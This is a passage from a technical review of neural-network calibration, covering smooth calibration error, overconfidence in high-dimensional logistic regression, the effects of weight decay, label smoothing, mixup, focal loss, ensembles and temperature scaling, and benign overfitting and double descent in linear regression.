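Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) turned this dependence into an exact condition in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* The true probabilities minimise a proper loss, but a network with a restricted architecture rarely reaches that minimum, so training on such a loss doesn't guarantee calibration. They showed that a network is calibrated if no simple correction of its outputs would lower the expected loss by much, which is a much weaker requirement than reaching the minimum.

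For a two-class model that reports $f(x)$ as the probability of class 1, a simple correction adds an adjustment $\eta(f(x))$ to each report. The adjustment must be gentle, meaning that it never changes by more than the report itself changes. Two quantities enter the theorem:

- The post-processing gap $G$ is the largest reduction in expected squared loss, $(y-f(x))^2$, that any such correction achieves.
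- The smooth calibration error $S$ is the largest average of $(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))$ over all gentle adjustments between −1 and 1. It is large if the model errs in the same direction over a whole range of reports.

For every model and every distribution of data,

$$S^2 \le G \le 2S$$

To prove the left-hand inequality, suppose the product of some gentle adjustment $\eta$ and the model's error averages $\beta$. Adding $\beta\eta$ to the reports changes the expected squared loss by $-2\beta^2$ plus $\beta^2$ times the average of $\eta^2$. That average is at most 1, so the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$. For example, a model that always reports 0.6 for a fair coin has $S = 0.1$, and correcting its report to 0.5 lowers the expected squared loss by 0.01.

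Smooth calibration error does not jump the way ECE does. In the example from Gopalan and Hu, where a model outputs 0.4999 and 0.5001 for two inputs whose labels are certain, ECE is almost 0.5 but $S$ is only about 0.00005. Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar theorem for cross-entropy, in which the corrections act on the logits.

Berta and colleagues' definition of calibration error allowed any correction. This theorem allows only gentle corrections, which are simple enough for a network to carry out with a few additional layers, so training might already have learned them. If such a correction still lowered the loss noticeably, further training or another layer would probably have achieved that reduction. Błasiok and colleagues describe this step as an intuition and have no proof that it applies to real training runs.

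The theorem concerns the loss on new data, but training minimises the loss on the training data. With a massive training set the two are almost the same, especially if the model sees each example only once, as in the training of many language models. Any simple correction that would help on new data would then help on the training data too, and training has a reason to make it. (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this reasoning to language models.)

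When a network interpolates its training data, larger logits lower the training loss, but smaller ones would lower the test loss. Training therefore misses the reduction in test loss that temperature scaling achieves afterwards. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) reports that networks trained with proper losses typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on validation data, despite near-perfect calibration on the training set.

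A model can also fail the condition because it can't express the correction, however much data it has. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input $x$ and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the best fit has a weight of about 1.45. The model is overconfident when it predicts a probability between 0.5 and 0.81, where the true probability is 0.5, and underconfident when it predicts more than 0.81, where the true probability is 1. A more flexible correction would remove both errors.

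### Overconfidence with a correct model and plenty of data

When a model is correct and trained on far more examples than it has parameters, neither interpolation nor a wrong model can cause overconfidence. Bai and colleagues still found overconfidence in this case, roughly proportional to $d/n$, the number of parameters per example. Their formula shows where it comes from.

Let $w^*$ be the true weights and $\hat w$ the fitted ones, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the model reports $p$, we know the fitted score $\hat w^\top x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but this only partly determines the true score $w^{*\top} x$. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the true score also follows a Gaussian distribution, with

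$$\text{mean} = \frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \|w^*\|\sin\theta$$

The share of such cases that belong to class 1 is the average of the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ over this distribution of possible true scores $s$.

Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A reported probability of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted score of 2.197. The true score then has a mean of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 \times 2.197 = 1.318$ and a standard deviation of $2 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.81} = 0.872$. Averaging the probability over this distribution of scores gives a true probability of about 0.76. The table shows the effects of length and direction separately.

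| Fitted length (true length 2) | Cosine | True probability when the model reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

A model whose weights have the same length as the true weights is still overconfident if they point in a slightly wrong direction. Part of its score is then irrelevant to the class, but its confidence depends on that part too. If the cosine between the fitted and true weights is 0.9, the fitted weights must be shorter than the true ones, with a length of about 1.6, for predictions made with 90% confidence to be correct 90% of the time.

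With a finite sample, the fitted direction is never exactly right, because the fit picks up some chance patterns in the labels. When $d/n$ is small, the angle between the fitted and true directions shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the overconfidence shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, so ten times as much data makes it about ten times smaller. The proof lets $d$ and $n$ grow together. In the classical analysis, where $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely.

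Simulations with 100 inputs and $d/n$ between 0.01 and 0.25 agreed closely with the formula, and the model was overconfident in every case. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model, so that the model would be correct for the data, and fitted it again. It was overconfident with both sets of labels, and more so with the artificial ones, so the result doesn't seem to depend on Gaussian inputs or on having only two classes.

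A correctly specified model is overconfident if the curve that turns its scores into probabilities bends downwards for all positive scores, as the logistic curve does, because averaging over uncertain scores then pulls the probability towards one half. Bai and colleagues constructed a different curve, close to $\tfrac12 + (z - \sin z)/4\pi$, that bends upwards for small positive scores. The model fitted with it was underconfident, but only for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. No curve can produce underconfidence at every level, since a probability can't exceed 1 and the curve must eventually level off.

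A single multiplier can remove most of this kind of overconfidence. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, showed how to estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights from the training data, if the covariance of the inputs is known, and how to use that angle to correct the predictions. The corrected model is calibrated when $d$ and $n$ are both large. They also studied Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one number and adds another, both chosen on held-out data. For an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic one, Platt scaling converges to the same correction as the held-out set grows, and no other function of the score gives a lower expected loss.

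### Separating parameters from inputs

In Bai and colleagues' model every input has exactly one weight, so $d$ is the number of inputs and also the number of weights. Their result therefore doesn't show whether overconfidence comes from having many parameters or many inputs. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a random features model. The model passes $d$ inputs through a fixed layer of random weights to produce $p$ features, and training adjusts only the $p$ weights on those features. The paper keeps two training examples per input and varies $p$. The labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 33% of the time.

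With almost no penalty on large weights, the model was overconfident at every size. Calibration was worst near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training label. At the threshold, when the model predicted a probability of 0.75, the true probability was on average only 0.5. Adding parameters beyond that point improved calibration. Classification error also peaks near this threshold and then falls, a pattern known as double descent.

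Bai and colleagues' formula shows how a report can become so uninformative. As the fitted weights grow without limit, the mean true score for any fixed report goes to zero, and the average true probability goes to one half. This happens because a very overconfident model reports 0.75 only for inputs almost exactly on its decision boundary. Without a penalty, the weights of any interpolating model grow this way, so inputs with a report of 0.75 would have an average true probability of one half at every model size beyond the threshold. The improvement with more parameters must therefore depend on the small remaining penalty or on stopping the fit early.

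With stronger penalties, the most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest classification error, the peak in error disappeared, but the model remained overconfident, and its calibration was still worst near the threshold. Choosing the penalty by test cross-entropy gave somewhat more errors but better calibration, with the model passing from overconfidence to underconfidence as $p$ grew. Choosing the penalty by error and then applying temperature scaling worked best. It gave the lowest error of the practical methods, with a calibration error of around 0.1 percentage points at a report of 0.75 and no peak near the threshold.

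They also tested a Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many plausible weight vectors instead of relying on one. It was close to calibrated at every size, although its classification error was about the same as that of the model tuned by cross-entropy. Its better calibration suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from treating a single fitted direction as certainly right, as in the logistic model.

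These results contradict the simple rule that more parameters mean more overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that wider networks were worse calibrated, but their networks learned features from photographs. Clarté and colleagues assumed Gaussian inputs and a fixed first layer, and they name the lack of learned features as a main limitation.

### Which part needs memorisation

Choosing a model's weights by their loss on a finite sample always produces some overconfidence. The weight vector that fits the sample best is slightly too long, or points in a slightly wrong direction, for new data. This happens even if the model memorises no examples, and in the logistic model the effect shrinks as $d/n$ does. A model of the wrong form can also be overconfident at some confidence levels, as in the example with two overlapping classes, and more data doesn't correct this.

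Memorisation removes the limit on the logits, so confidence can rise until ECE equals the test error. The change is gradual, since test ECE in the reused-image run began to rise while the network was still misclassifying training images. Test ECE depends on how far training error has fallen below test error, and complete memorisation is the extreme case.

We can't use these formulas to calculate how much each cause contributes in a deep image classifier, because $d/n$ has no obvious counterpart in a network that learns its own features. The comparison of fresh and reused images is the most direct evidence that fitting the same examples repeatedly accounts for the larger share. Both cases used the same vision transformer, and its test ECE went to zero when it trained on each image only once.

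## What regularisation changes in accuracy and in calibration

When a network can fit every training label, larger logits keep lowering its training loss. Regularisation counters this in different ways. Weight decay shrinks the weights, label smoothing and mixup soften the targets, focal loss reduces the pressure towards certainty, and data augmentation varies the images. Ensembling averages the outputs of several networks without changing how each is trained. Most of these methods lower confidence, which improves calibration only until confidence has fallen to the level of accuracy. Their effect on accuracy is separate and often small.

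### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the length of the weight vector to the training loss $L$:

$$L_\lambda(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

With the penalty and a learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. The penalised loss has its minimum at finite weights. For one weight $w$ and one training example whose score is $w$, the minimum is where $1/(1+e^{w}) = \lambda w$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the score stops growing at 3.4, a confidence of 0.966. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it stops at 5.2, a confidence of 0.995.

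The clearest controlled evidence on calibration is still the 2017 test in which a ResNet's calibration kept improving as weight decay increased past the level that was best for accuracy. It is less obvious why weight decay helps accuracy. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on parts of CIFAR-5m, the synthetic collection that Carrell and colleagues used. After many passes over a small part, the network with weight decay still reached zero training error, but its test error was lower than that of the network without weight decay. Small weights alone can't explain the gain, because on CIFAR-10, networks with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates ended with the same weight length and training loss but different test errors.

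Their explanation is based on the noise in training, which arises because each step uses a small random batch. This noise fades as the training loss approaches zero, but weight decay keeps the loss from getting that low. If the learning rate is also large, the noise persists and, they conjecture, acts like a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Consistent with this, test error on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and $\lambda$, and was lowest when the product was about 0.005. If they are right, weight decay improves accuracy through the noise during training but affects confidence through the size of the final logits, so the same $\lambda$ need not be best for both.

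Language models often see each piece of text about once, and their training and test losses are nearly equal even without weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model this way, and weight decay lowered its final training loss. They got the same loss curve without weight decay by changing the learning rate during training, so the benefit came from larger steps relative to the size of the weights. Weight decay also kept training from diverging when they used low-precision numbers.

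Repeating the text makes overfitting a problem again. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words and pieces of words), repeated many times. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, validation loss eventually rose with more epochs or more parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value, and larger models were again better. Extrapolating to unlimited size, they estimated a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the usual recipe. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm from repetition as a separate term in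 the loss, and found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut that term's coefficient by about 70%.

Better calibration can't account for the whole gain in cross-entropy, since Kim and colleagues' regularised models also answered more benchmark questions correctly.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

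$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The training loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities. This requires a logit gap of $\ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5$, and a larger gap would raise the loss.

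Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested label smoothing on a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The ECE was 15.0% with ordinary targets and 2.4% with smoothed targets ($\alpha = 0.05$), about as low as the 2.1% that temperature scaling achieved on the ordinary network. On ImageNet, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 2.2%. Accuracy hardly changed with $\alpha = 0.1$, rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on ImageNet.

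The results were less favourable for their English-to-German translation model. Smoothing lowered its ECE from 5.6% to 1.9% and brought its translations closer to human ones, but made its cross-entropy worse than the ordinary model's. Adjusting the temperature of either model didn't close this gap, so smoothing had probably raised the refinement error.

### Mixup and data augmentation

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

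$$\tilde x = m x_i + (1-m) x_j, \qquad \tilde y = m y_i + (1-m) y_j$$

An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The proportion $m$ is random, and one setting controls how even the blends tend to be. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found the lowest ECE with this setting between 0.2 and 0.4, while higher values made the networks underconfident. Earlier work had found the best accuracy between 0.1 and 0.4, so the same value can suit both accuracy and calibration. On ImageNet, mixup was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods Thulasidasan and colleagues compared.

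Mixup changes both the images and the labels. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images as before but gave each blend only the label of the image that made up most of it. This ordinary data augmentation didn't bring the calibration benefit of full mixup. Augmentation can raise accuracy, as random crops did in the 2017 experiments, but it leaves the target at 1. An altered copy is also less useful than a fresh photograph, because it carries no new information about how often such images belong to another class.

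### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the probability $p$ of the true class rises:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For other values of $\gamma$, Mukhoti and colleagues' formula for the last layer gives the size of each example's gradient relative to cross-entropy, depending on the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the correct class. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient is 1.29 times as large as under cross-entropy at $p = 0.1$, 0.38 times at $p = 0.5$, and 0.004 times at $p = 0.9$. It never disappears entirely, because the loss reaches zero only at $p = 1$.

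Focal loss is not a proper loss. If the true probability of a class is 0.9, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest on average when the model predicts about 0.65. Focal loss can still improve calibration because this bias towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that comes from memorising the training set, though not necessarily exactly.

Mukhoti and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$ for examples with $p$ below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. This lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 17.5% to 4.5%, and its test error stayed at about 23%. On CIFAR-10, test error rose in all four networks they tried, by at most about half a percentage point. With $\gamma$ fixed at 3, a small network that judged whether film reviews were positive became so underconfident that its ECE rose from 7.4% to 16.1%. Its best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits.

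### Ensembles

If an ensemble averages probabilities, its confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.4, with "dog" as the only alternative. The second network therefore predicts "dog" with confidence 0.6, and the members' average confidence is 0.795. The ensemble predicts "cat" with confidence 0.695. Confidence falls most where the members disagree, and disagreement is often a sign of a mistake. Accuracy usually also rises, so if the members are overconfident, both changes reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy.

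If the members of an ensemble are already calibrated or underconfident, averaging their predictions makes calibration worse. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, trained Wide ResNets on both CIFAR collections with ensembles, mixup or both. Each method improved calibration when used alone. Together they raised accuracy further but made the ECE worse than that of an ensemble without mixup, because the combined model was underconfident. Strong label smoothing had the same effect. The researchers then applied mixup only to classes on which the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy. In one type of ensemble, this cut the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with full mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Augmentation without soft labels may combine better with ensembles. *Diverse Ensembles Improve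 Calibration* (2020) reports gains in both accuracy and calibration from giving each member a different kind of augmentation.

Kim and colleagues found a similar interaction in language models. A large ensemble did better when its members were trained with about half the weight decay and twice as many epochs as worked best for a single model. With 300 million parameters per member, this lowered the estimated loss of an ensemble with unlimited members from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member overfits more, but averaging across members removes much of the harm.

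### Why the best strengths differ

A short calculation for label smoothing shows what the best strength for calibration depends on. Suppose a network matches its smoothed targets exactly and is as confident on new images as on training images. Its confidence is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, which equals its accuracy on new images if

$$\alpha = \text{test error} \times \frac{K}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, the formula gives $\alpha = 0.11$ for a test error of 10% and half that for 5%. Real networks need less smoothing because they are less confident on new images than on training images. For Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the formula gives 0.28, but 0.05 was enough.

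The best regularisation strength does depend on test error, however. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. As accuracy rose with more data, the strength that gave the lowest ECE fell for label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits. A strength tuned on one data set may therefore be wrong for another.

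This rule does not apply to accuracy. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues found that a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving as label smoothing increased up to $\alpha = 0.6$. At that value the labelled class has a target of 0.46, so a network that matched the target would be less than 50% confident on training images that it classifies almost perfectly.

### Regularised networks after temperature scaling

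Wang and colleagues mainly object that such comparisons stop too early. They trained 32-layer ResNets on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on news articles, five times with each loss, and then applied temperature scaling.

| Data | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 3.03% | 0.72% |
| SVHN | Label smoothing | 95.2% | 1.84% | 1.35% |
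| SVHN | Focal loss | 94.8% | 1.01% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.43% | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.72% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 87.8% | 3.00% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.53% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.27% | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 60.4% | 2.34% | 2.14% |
| News, 20 categories | Cross-entropy | 72.9% | 20.82% | 3.11% |
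| News, 20 categories | Label smoothing | 72.8% | 5.85% | 5.22% |
| News, 20 categories | Focal loss | 59.2% | 3.82% | 3.77% |

Cross-entropy has the highest ECE of the three on all four data sets before scaling, but the lowest on three of them after scaling. The exception is the news articles, where the penalty on logits has a lower ECE. With a second correction, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on validation data, cross-entropy has the lowest ECE on all four data sets.

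Differences among the values below about 2% may be due to chance, but label smoothing was clearly worse after scaling on CIFAR-10 and the news articles. The comparison is weaker because Wang and colleagues picked the strength with the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling, rather than the one that would do best afterwards. For focal loss, this choice lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and almost 14 on the news articles, which few people would accept in practice.

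To explain the results, they measured how difficult each training image was by recording the epoch after which the network never misclassified it again. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly reflected this difficulty. With label smoothing, easy and hard images ended up with nearly the same logits, and temperature scaling can't restore the lost difference. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) offers a more benign account, in which training on soft labels mainly shrinks the network's internal features and so works much like temperature scaling. But if shrinking were the only effect, networks trained with and without label smoothing would be equally well calibrated after temperature scaling.

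Müller and colleagues found independent evidence that label smoothing loses information. They trained small networks to imitate the probabilities of a larger one on handwritten digits. When the large network was trained with dropout, its error was 0.67% and the small network's was 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the large network's error fell to 0.59%, but the small network's rose to 0.91%. Label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, so it removes information about which digits resemble each other. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem about the limits of temperature scaling assumes similar logits for all wrong classes, and label smoothing also brings a network closer to that assumption.

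The strongest evidence against this objection came earlier, from Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared losses after temperature scaling on 11 combinations of data and network. Label smoothing gave worse calibration than cross-entropy in all 11, as Wang and colleagues later found too, but focal loss with varying $\gamma$ gave better calibration in all 11. Some differences were large, such as a calibration error of 1.8% instead of 5.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. These networks lost little accuracy with focal loss, which may be why the two papers disagree about it. Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse of focal loss, which puts more weight on confident examples. After scaling, it gave better calibration than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets but not on SVHN, so making networks more overconfident before scaling isn't a general remedy either.

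Theoretical results on mixup are more favourable than experimental ones. Chidambaram and Ge proved that a modified form of mixup can give reasonably good calibration on overlapping classes where temperature scaling fails. On real images, *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms an earlier finding that mixup can be worse calibrated than ordinary training after temperature scaling is applied to both. *h-calibration* (2025) lists negative reports for many of the training-time methods, along with the accuracy they lose and the retraining they require. A July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation.

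### Training and calibrating together

If a correction applied after training can change which training method is best, one might try to learn the network and the correction together. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) do this in *Calibration in One Go*, using ordinary cross-entropy and no separate correction step. In their simplest version, the last layer serves as the correction and is trained more slowly than the other layers. On CIFAR-100, for example, its learning rate is a hundredth of theirs. They trained 101-layer ResNets five times with each method.

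| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| Joint training | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

On CIFAR-10, joint training only matched temperature scaling, and matrix scaling did better than both, with a cross-entropy of 0.28. Much of the large improvement on CIFAR-100 is refinement, since accuracy also rose by more than five percentage points. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. After temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' 2017 ResNet had an accuracy of 72% and a cross-entropy of 1.04, both slightly better than joint training achieved.

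Besides slowing the last layer, joint training used a different learning-rate schedule, which Kalampalikis and colleagues describe as cutting the rate to a tenth every ten epochs. With this schedule, the steps of all 300 epochs add up to about 11 epochs at the initial rate, so training practically ends early. The method needs no data to fit a correction, but the researchers still used validation data to tune the learning rates and choose the best epoch. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, joint training was less accurate than ordinary training (68.8% compared with 74.3%), and its cross-entropy was higher than with temperature scaling (1.57 compared with 1.19). Joint training is a promising simplification, but these results don't show that it calibrates better than temperature scaling on a well-trained network.

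### What counts as weak regularisation

The learning rate can regularise a network without appearing in the loss, so a network trained with little or no weight decay is not necessarily weakly regularised, though researchers often call it that. The learning-rate schedule in *Calibration in One Go* has this effect, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that the learning rate changed test error even when the penalty, the final weight length and the training loss were all the same.

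If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because the normalisation cancels the change. A penalty on those weights therefore can't restrict what the network computes. It does affect training, because it shortens the weight vector, and the same learning rate changes a shorter vector proportionally more. The effective step size for such layers is proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$, so halving the length of the weight vector has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Only weights without normalisation after them, such as those of the last layer, can raise the logits simply by growing.

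When studying confidence, it is more useful to call a network weakly regularised if its training loss can still fall far below its test loss. By this standard, a ResNet trained with a small weight decay for 100 passes over the same photographs is weakly regularised, even if it also uses random crops, whereas a language model trained on each text only once is not, even without weight decay.

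## How a model can fit noise and still predict well

In the 2017 random-label tests, weakly regularised networks fitted every wrong label and still learned from the correct ones. Statisticians have since worked out when this is possible in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Many results on classifiers build on the regression results.

### Hiding noise in many weak directions

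Suppose that every label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With more inputs than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to this interpolator if it starts from zero weights. Even the true weights have a squared error of $\sigma^2$ on new data, so the interpolator predicts well if it adds little to that error.

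Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples whose inputs vary along uncorrelated directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of the inputs. Ten strong directions have variance 1 each and carry all the signal. Another $p$ directions are weak, with a tiny variance $\epsilon$ each, and are unrelated to the label.

The ten strong weights can't match 1,000 random numbers, so they leave a residual $r_i$ on each training example $i$, and the weak weights have to make up for it. If $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the weak parts of any two training examples are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about $p\epsilon$. The model can therefore correct each example almost separately, by adding a small multiple of that example's own weak part, $r_i/(p\epsilon)$, to its weights. The weak part of a new example is almost at right angles to all the training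 ones, so the corrections add up to only a small random error there, with variance

$$\epsilon \times \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{p\epsilon}\right)^2 p\epsilon = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i r_i^2 \approx \frac{n}{p}\,\sigma^2$$

The weak variance $\epsilon$ cancels out. The $k$ strong weights also fit some of the noise, which adds about $k\sigma^2/n$, as in ordinary regression. With 100,000 weak directions, each of these amounts is $0.01\sigma^2$, so the noise adds only $0.02\sigma^2$ to the model's error on new data, even though the model has fitted all of it. With 2,000 weak directions, the noise adds $0.51\sigma^2$.

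### Effective ranks

In real data, directions rarely fall into two neat groups. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions effectively remain after the first $k$ with two effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

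Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are small if a few directions account for most of the remaining variance. For example, if each variance is half the one before, $r_k = 2$ and $R_k = 3$ for every $k$, even with infinitely many directions.

The strong directions end at the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant larger than 1. If this $k$ is well below $n$, the noise adds an expected error of the order

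$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

Bartlett and colleagues proved that this is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. If no such $k$ exists, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$, however large the sample. The table uses $n = 1{,}000$ and, for simplicity, $b = 1$.

| Variances of the directions | $k$ | $R_k$ | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
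| 10 strong, 100,000 equal weak | 10 | 100,000 | $0.02\sigma^2$ |
| 10 strong, 2,000 equal weak | 10 | 2,000 | $0.51\sigma^2$ |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/100,000 | 154 | 6,480 | $0.31\sigma^2$ |
| Each half the one before | none | – | at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$ |

The third row has about as many directions as the first, but their variances are so unequal that noise adds fifteen times as much error. The second row is a borderline case, because 2,000 is only twice $n$ and the theorem's constant $b$ may be larger than 2. With so few weak directions, the training examples are no longer nearly perpendicular to one another. An exact calculation for Gaussian inputs gives an added error of about $1.0\sigma^2$, twice the estimate in the table. With 100,000 weak directions, the exact and approximate values agree closely.

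### What the weak directions do to the signal

The weak directions also affect the strong weights. For any strong weights $\theta$, correcting the residuals takes weak weights with a squared length of about $\sum_i r_i^2/(p\epsilon)$. The shortest solution overall therefore minimises the sum of this and $\|\theta\|^2$, which is the same as minimising

$$\sum_i r_i^2 + p\epsilon\,\|\theta\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, the standard method of penalising large weights in a linear model. The penalty's strength equals the total variance of the weak directions, so the model has a form of weight decay even though the training loss contains no penalty term.

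The penalty multiplies the strong weights by about $n/(n + p\epsilon)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and a total weak variance $p\epsilon$ of 100, this factor is 0.91, and the shrinkage adds an error equal to 0.8% of the signal's variance. If the total weak variance is 1,000, the factor is one half and the error is 25%. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) add in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* that the model learns almost nothing about any signal in the weak directions.

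Benign overfitting thus requires many weak directions whose total variance is still small compared with $n$. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, Bartlett and colleagues showed that variances proportional to $1/(k \ln^{\beta} k)$ for large $k$ satisfy both if $\beta > 1$, but that variances falling like $1/k^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ shrink too fast. The requirements are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite and can grow with $n$. Adding a little independent noise to every input variable then makes overfitting benign if the number of variables grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small.

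When the weak directions already act as a penalty, adding an explicit one may make the total penalty too large. Tsigler and Bartlett's *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) mentions a proof that a negative ridge penalty can help in a model with one strong direction, presumably because it cancels part of the penalty from the weak directions.

### Double descent

Fitting noise does the most harm when a model has just enough weights to fit the training data. If the number of inputs $p$ equals the number of training examples $n$, only one weight vector fits every label, and fitting the noise can require very large weights. With more inputs, many weight vectors fit, and the shortest can have much smaller weights.

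The simplest case has $p$ inputs of equal variance. For large $n$ and $p$, with $\gamma = p/n$ below 1, the noise adds $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, a formula that *When predict can also explain* applies to models of brain activity. Above 1, the minimum-norm interpolator adds $\sigma^2/(\gamma - 1)$ but loses a share $1 - 1/\gamma$ of the signal's variance. With 1,000 training examples this gives:

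| Inputs | Error added by noise | Share of signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1.0\sigma^2$ | 0% |
| 900 | $9\sigma^2$ | 0% |
| 1,100 | $10\sigma^2$ | 9% |
| 2,000 | $1.0\sigma^2$ | 50% |
| 100,000 | $0.01\sigma^2$ | 99% |

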